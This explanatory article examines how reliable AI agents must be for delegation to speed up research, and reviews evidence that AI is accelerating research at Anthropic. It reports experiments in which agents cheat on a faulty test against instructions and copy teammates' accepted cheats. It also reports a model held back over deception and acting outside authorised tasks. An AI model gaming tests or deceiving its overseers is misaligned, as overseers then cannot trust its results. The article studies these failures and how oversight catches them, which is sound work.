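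Under the threshold formula, with the usual checking time, checking stops being worthwhile at 99.9 percent reliability if an undetected error costs about 250 times as much as the task. For an eight-hour task, that is roughly a year of one person's work. A threshold of 99.999 percent corresponds to an error that costs 25,000 times as much as the task, or about 100 years of work. Few experiments have that much to lose, but an error that ruins a large training run could come close. If an error in an eight-hour task worth $800 ruins the $14.4 million run from the earlier example, the loss is 18,000 times the cost of the task, and the threshold is 99.9986 percent.

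So the Princeton estimate is plausible for the most expensive work but much too strict for an ordinary experiment. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction themselves, writing that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant "yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

### Do errors spread between agents?

The calculations so far treat failures as independent. When agents in a team read each other's work, one agent's failure could make other agents more likely to fail. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether this happens with cheating.

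Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. It could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated.

Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. If agents in a team of 16 cheated independently 7 percent of the time, the team would produce about one cheat per round. At the 94 percent rate, one accepted cheat that everyone sees would lead about 14 of the other 15 agents to cheat in the next round.

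These errors are not independent, so a success rate measured on single agents can be badly wrong for a team. Taking a majority vote among the agents would not help, because the majority would be cheating. Random checks, however, work better when errors cluster. If 14 of 15 results are bad, checking any two will reveal the problem.

In one experiment, catching cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats in the record were labelled "rejected". A group that relies on AI reviewers might therefore let very few cheats through and still waste a lot of computing on work it has to reject. Removing rejected work from the record might help more than labelling it, because agents would no longer see it and copy it.

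Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the code carried no labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 percent were cheating after three rounds.

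Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings but not others. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents on the second problem cheated. Starting each task with a fresh agent may therefore be an easy precaution.

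Some models may not copy cheats at all. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models resist cheating may depend on the setting. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a test that honest work could not pass. Ordinary research tasks rarely create such a strong incentive to cheat, so cheating would probably spread more slowly there. The experiments also don't show whether honest mistakes spread in the same way.

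### Reliability in a forecast of automated coding

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, models when AI companies will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. At that point, the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The version of the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolated METR's time horizons and guessed how long a horizon the milestone would require.

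That approach requires knowing what time horizon would make engineers unnecessary, and nobody does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone. The forecast also depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last. According to Kwa, changing that assumption alone can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050.

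Since August 2026, the model has relied mainly on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In this mode it has no separate threshold for reliability, so there is no need to decide whether 80 or 99 percent is enough. A more reliable agent brings the milestone closer only by raising the uplift.

A simplified version of the forecast uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's central estimates for them are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and five months for the uplift minus 1 to double. Going from 2 to 20 takes just over four such doublings, which puts the milestone in May 2028. A twentyfold speedup leaves three minutes of human time for every hour the work once took. If checking takes a quarter of the original task time, the speedup can't exceed fourfold, even if describing the task takes no time. So the forecast implicitly assumes that people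 will stop checking most code or that checking will take very little time.

The full model can represent either a sudden or a gradual change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that one setting determines how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. Depending on this setting, agents may be able to do most tasks long before the last few, or become able to do nearly all of them at about the same time. The modellers choose the setting to match their estimates of how fast uplift is growing now. The model also assumes that better coding helps less and less as experiments run short of computing power, so fully automating coding would not by itself make research 20 times faster.

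In November 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration by then at less than 4 percent. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, and now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They reached no strong conclusion about why the model was wrong. One possible explanation is that agents abruptly stopped needing supervision, but steady progress that was faster than expected could also explain the error.

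## What does the record inside AI companies show?

The available evidence, most of it from Anthropic, fits a rapid acceleration of research at AI companies over about a year better than a single jump. We would expect a jump if agents had suddenly stopped needing supervision. The evidence on whether more reliable agents caused the acceleration is much weaker.

### What researchers expected

Before AI agents were much use for AI research, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers in the field for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. They saw unreliability as an obstacle to automating their work, along with AI's difficulty with open-ended planning, keeping track of long material, deep reasoning and novelty. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on tasks such as writing and debugging code.

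They thought some tasks needed less reliability than others. Debugging needed less because a fix is easy to verify, and fixing even simple errors saves time. Monitoring training runs might need high reliability, and interpreting results certainly would.

Owen also showed them two tests for agents, one on implementing a more efficient model component and one on debugging code for graphics chips. Most thought an AI system that could do such work would speed up AI research significantly. One objection was that agents might still be too unreliable to be useful, and the interviewees asked for more detailed measures of reliability. Five of the eight suggested measuring how much AI tools raise researchers' productivity, instead of testing agents alone. One called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit.

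In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers and asked more directly what path automation would take (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, March 2026). Seventeen described a gradual progression in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. In the first stage, human oversight would still limit the speed of research. The researchers disagreed about what would happen once AI could develop AI by itself, so a gradual start doesn't rule out a sudden change later.

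Four of the 25 described progress in terms of task length, from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a 40-hour working week, agents made that progress in little more than a year, though only at a 50% success rate.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants, so the count of 17 does not come from a representative sample of the field.

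### Asking the staff

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. It used the survey in its February risk report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low.

METR reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

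The sample is too small to support a strong conclusion. Even if all 15 remaining answers were "no", the share of the whole staff who would have said "yes" could plausibly be as high as 18 percent, because a random sample of 15 would then have a 5 percent chance of including none of them.

The question also leaves out most of what matters for delegation. In the worked example, an agent with an 80 percent success rate doubles the researcher's speed on delegated tasks, but it would not count as a replacement for a researcher. METR similarly objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't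 see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In the next survey, in March 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a median fourfold increase in their own output. According to wunan on LessWrong, an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) gave a median of two times and a mean of over three for the heaviest users, so a few people must have reported very large gains.

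Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

Anthropic wrote in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that overall progress rises roughly with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed when computing power stays the same. By that estimate, making researchers four times as fast would make overall progress about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), which is more than Anthropic reported.

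People also misjudge their own speed. In the 2025 trial in which AI made developers' tasks take 19 percent longer, the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20 percent. Anthropic's researchers have far more practice with agents, so they may not make the same mistake.

People can get more done with AI without producing proportionally more value. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed gain of three times, but a gain in the value of the work of only 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have used agents to map the dependencies between a project's tasks, or to redo all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Nobody would have done these tasks by hand, and they aren't worth the time they would have taken that way.

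### Code and success rates

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa used this count to estimate how much more research each person does. Under the simplest formula, the total gain is the square root of the gain in code, assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that nothing else has sped up. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, code written with AI was an estimated 1.83 times as long, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. The table applies the formula to three quarters of Anthropic's data, with and without a correction for this extra length.

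| Quarter | Code per person | Estimated research per person | If AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.2x |
| Early 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.8x |
| Spring 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 2.1x |

The biggest rise came in early 2026, around the time staff got Mythos Preview. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of it, because AI was probably already writing most of the code in late 2025. Kwa's central estimate of the gain for the spring is about 2.5 times. The gain could be below two times if much of the new code is barely useful, or if people spend more time coding because agents have made it more fun.

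The quarterly figures rise quickly but don't show a jump in reliability, since use can also surge when an agent passes break-even.

Anthropic has published one figure close to a success rate for its own work. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Under the worked example's assumptions, a 26 percent success rate gives a speedup of 0.96, and a 76 percent rate gives 1.85. On these tasks, delegation may have gone from slightly slowing researchers down to nearly doubling their speed in half a year.

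That is probably too optimistic, because vague tasks take longer to describe and check. If describing and checking together took 45 percent of the task time, the speedup at a 76 percent success rate would be about 1.4. The 76 percent figure comes from Anthropic alone, and two data points six months apart are too few to tell whether the success rate climbed steadily or jumped.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

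The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

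The public part of the argument is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic calculates AECI for both released and internal models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Calculation | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x to 3x would not surprise it) |
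| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95 percent confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a 50 percent success rate is most often enough.

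METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues translate this guess into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI, which is about what attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI gives on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 is 1.74).

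Despite this, METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. The work therefore sped up while people were still involved in those parts. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggest AI could soon make such contributions on its own.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could help its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

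Outsiders can see the evidence that AECI scores are rising faster, but the redactions hide the evidence that AI is the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are very uncertain about it too.

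METR disclosed other reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. Midway through the project, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

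The difference between "nearly twice" and "twice" matters under Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

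In a document released in August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

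### How much faster are the researchers?

Researchers must become more than twice as fast to double progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates the required speedup in three steps.

Better models come from better algorithms and more training compute, and AI is speeding up only the improvement in algorithms. If each had contributed half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

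Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithms, so a two- to threefold gain requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

Researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster, which makes new ones harder to find. Sustaining the higher rate takes ever more work, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which appears to support that estimate but is open to the same doubts as the earlier fourfold figure.

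Greenblatt's formula gives a much smaller figure. For AI to speed up progress by 1.7 times, researchers need to be only about 2.6 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate for the spring.

In the worked example, a researcher who checks everything can work at most 3.3 times as fast on delegated tasks, even with a perfect agent. A gain of 2.6 times is possible under that limit if researchers delegate nearly all of their work to very reliable agents. A gain of ten times is far above the limit, so to reach it Anthropic's staff would have to check results very quickly or leave many of them unchecked. The public evidence doesn't settle which of the two figures is closer to the truth.

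### A step at Mythos Preview or a smooth rise?

Anthropic's scores rose by about eight points in the two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. In Anthropic's first analysis after that, the estimated acceleration depended heavily on when it was assumed to begin. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before if the change began at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began at Opus 4.6. With so few models after the change, one unusually good model could produce the larger figure.

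With Anthropic's internal models included, the data look more like a faster rate of progress starting around the end of 2025 than a one-time jump in the spring of 2026. The newer points keep rising along the faster trend, and the estimated acceleration goes from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, but the internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

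Unreleased models will probably remain important to this question. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep such models internal, people who study only public models could see a sudden jump when a company releases one it had withheld, even if progress inside the company was smooth.

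A jump in a model's score is also poor evidence that the model speeds up research much more than earlier models did. Researchers built Mythos Preview mostly with the help of earlier models, so any benefit from using it should appear in later models.

The acceleration attributed to AI may have grown quickly during 2026. One version of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that it rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November. Both numbers depend on rough judgements, and an increase of that size could occur without the need for supervision suddenly disappearing.

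AI progress could also accelerate itself by making AI research more productive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computing power if each point raised productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9 percent. Over ten points, a 15 percent gain per point would multiply productivity by 4, compared with 2.4 for a 9 percent gain. The 9 percent estimate relies on engineers' reported gains and dates from September, before METR published its assessment. The gain per point also seems to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

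### How much do companies delegate?

Anthropic says its staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots until 2025. Agents then began to write and edit whole files, and now they also run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The company says its engineers mostly direct the agents and review their code.

The company also cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That figure is a time horizon measured in human working time, so it doesn't show how long the agent runs before a person has to step in. The time between interventions would better measure supervision.

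OpenAI has reported roughly hundredfold growth in its internal use of AI for coding. This is strong evidence that people are giving agents more to do, but greater reliability can't account for the growth by itself. If a company retries each task until it succeeds, raising the success rate from 50 to 100 percent halves the number of attempts per task. Most of the growth must therefore come from more tasks, longer tasks, more users or more agents per problem. Greater reliability may have encouraged all of these, but lower prices would have done so too.

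More capable agents can also be harder to leave unsupervised. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

A success rate can miss this kind of failure, because an agent can produce a good result while doing something it wasn't permitted to do. A researcher who worries about that has to check the agent's actions as well as its output. If the extra check raises *c* from 0.25 to 0.35 in the worked example, the speedup at 90 percent success falls from 2.5 to 2.0, the same as at 80 percent success without the extra check.

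### Separating reliability from everything else

New models usually succeed more often, work faster, cost less per task and handle more kinds of work, all at once. Any of these can speed up research. Take a researcher who delegates 60 percent of the work to an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, for an overall speedup of 1.43. Three quite different improvements would each raise it to 1.56:

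| Improvement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds more often | 80% | 90% |
| Checking takes less time (*c*) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The researcher can delegate more of the work | 60% | 72% |

A company that measured only its total output couldn't tell these apart. METR's assessment doesn't separate them either, and according to Bot Mutiny it gives no figures for individual stages of model training. Reliability probably contributed, since Anthropic's success rate on hard coding tasks rose, but the rise doesn't show how much.

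Differences in computing power also complicate the comparison. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, informally estimates that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have. A company with far more computing power can run many attempts at once and keep the best, wherever a program can check them. Its research could speed up a great deal even if the success rate of a single attempt stayed the same.

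Companies could collect the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to share how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their time, which would show whether they are spending more or less of it on checking. There is little data on how often human reviewers miss AI's errors. Chan and colleagues also suggest going back over past work to see how well human oversight caught problems, and they expect this to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.
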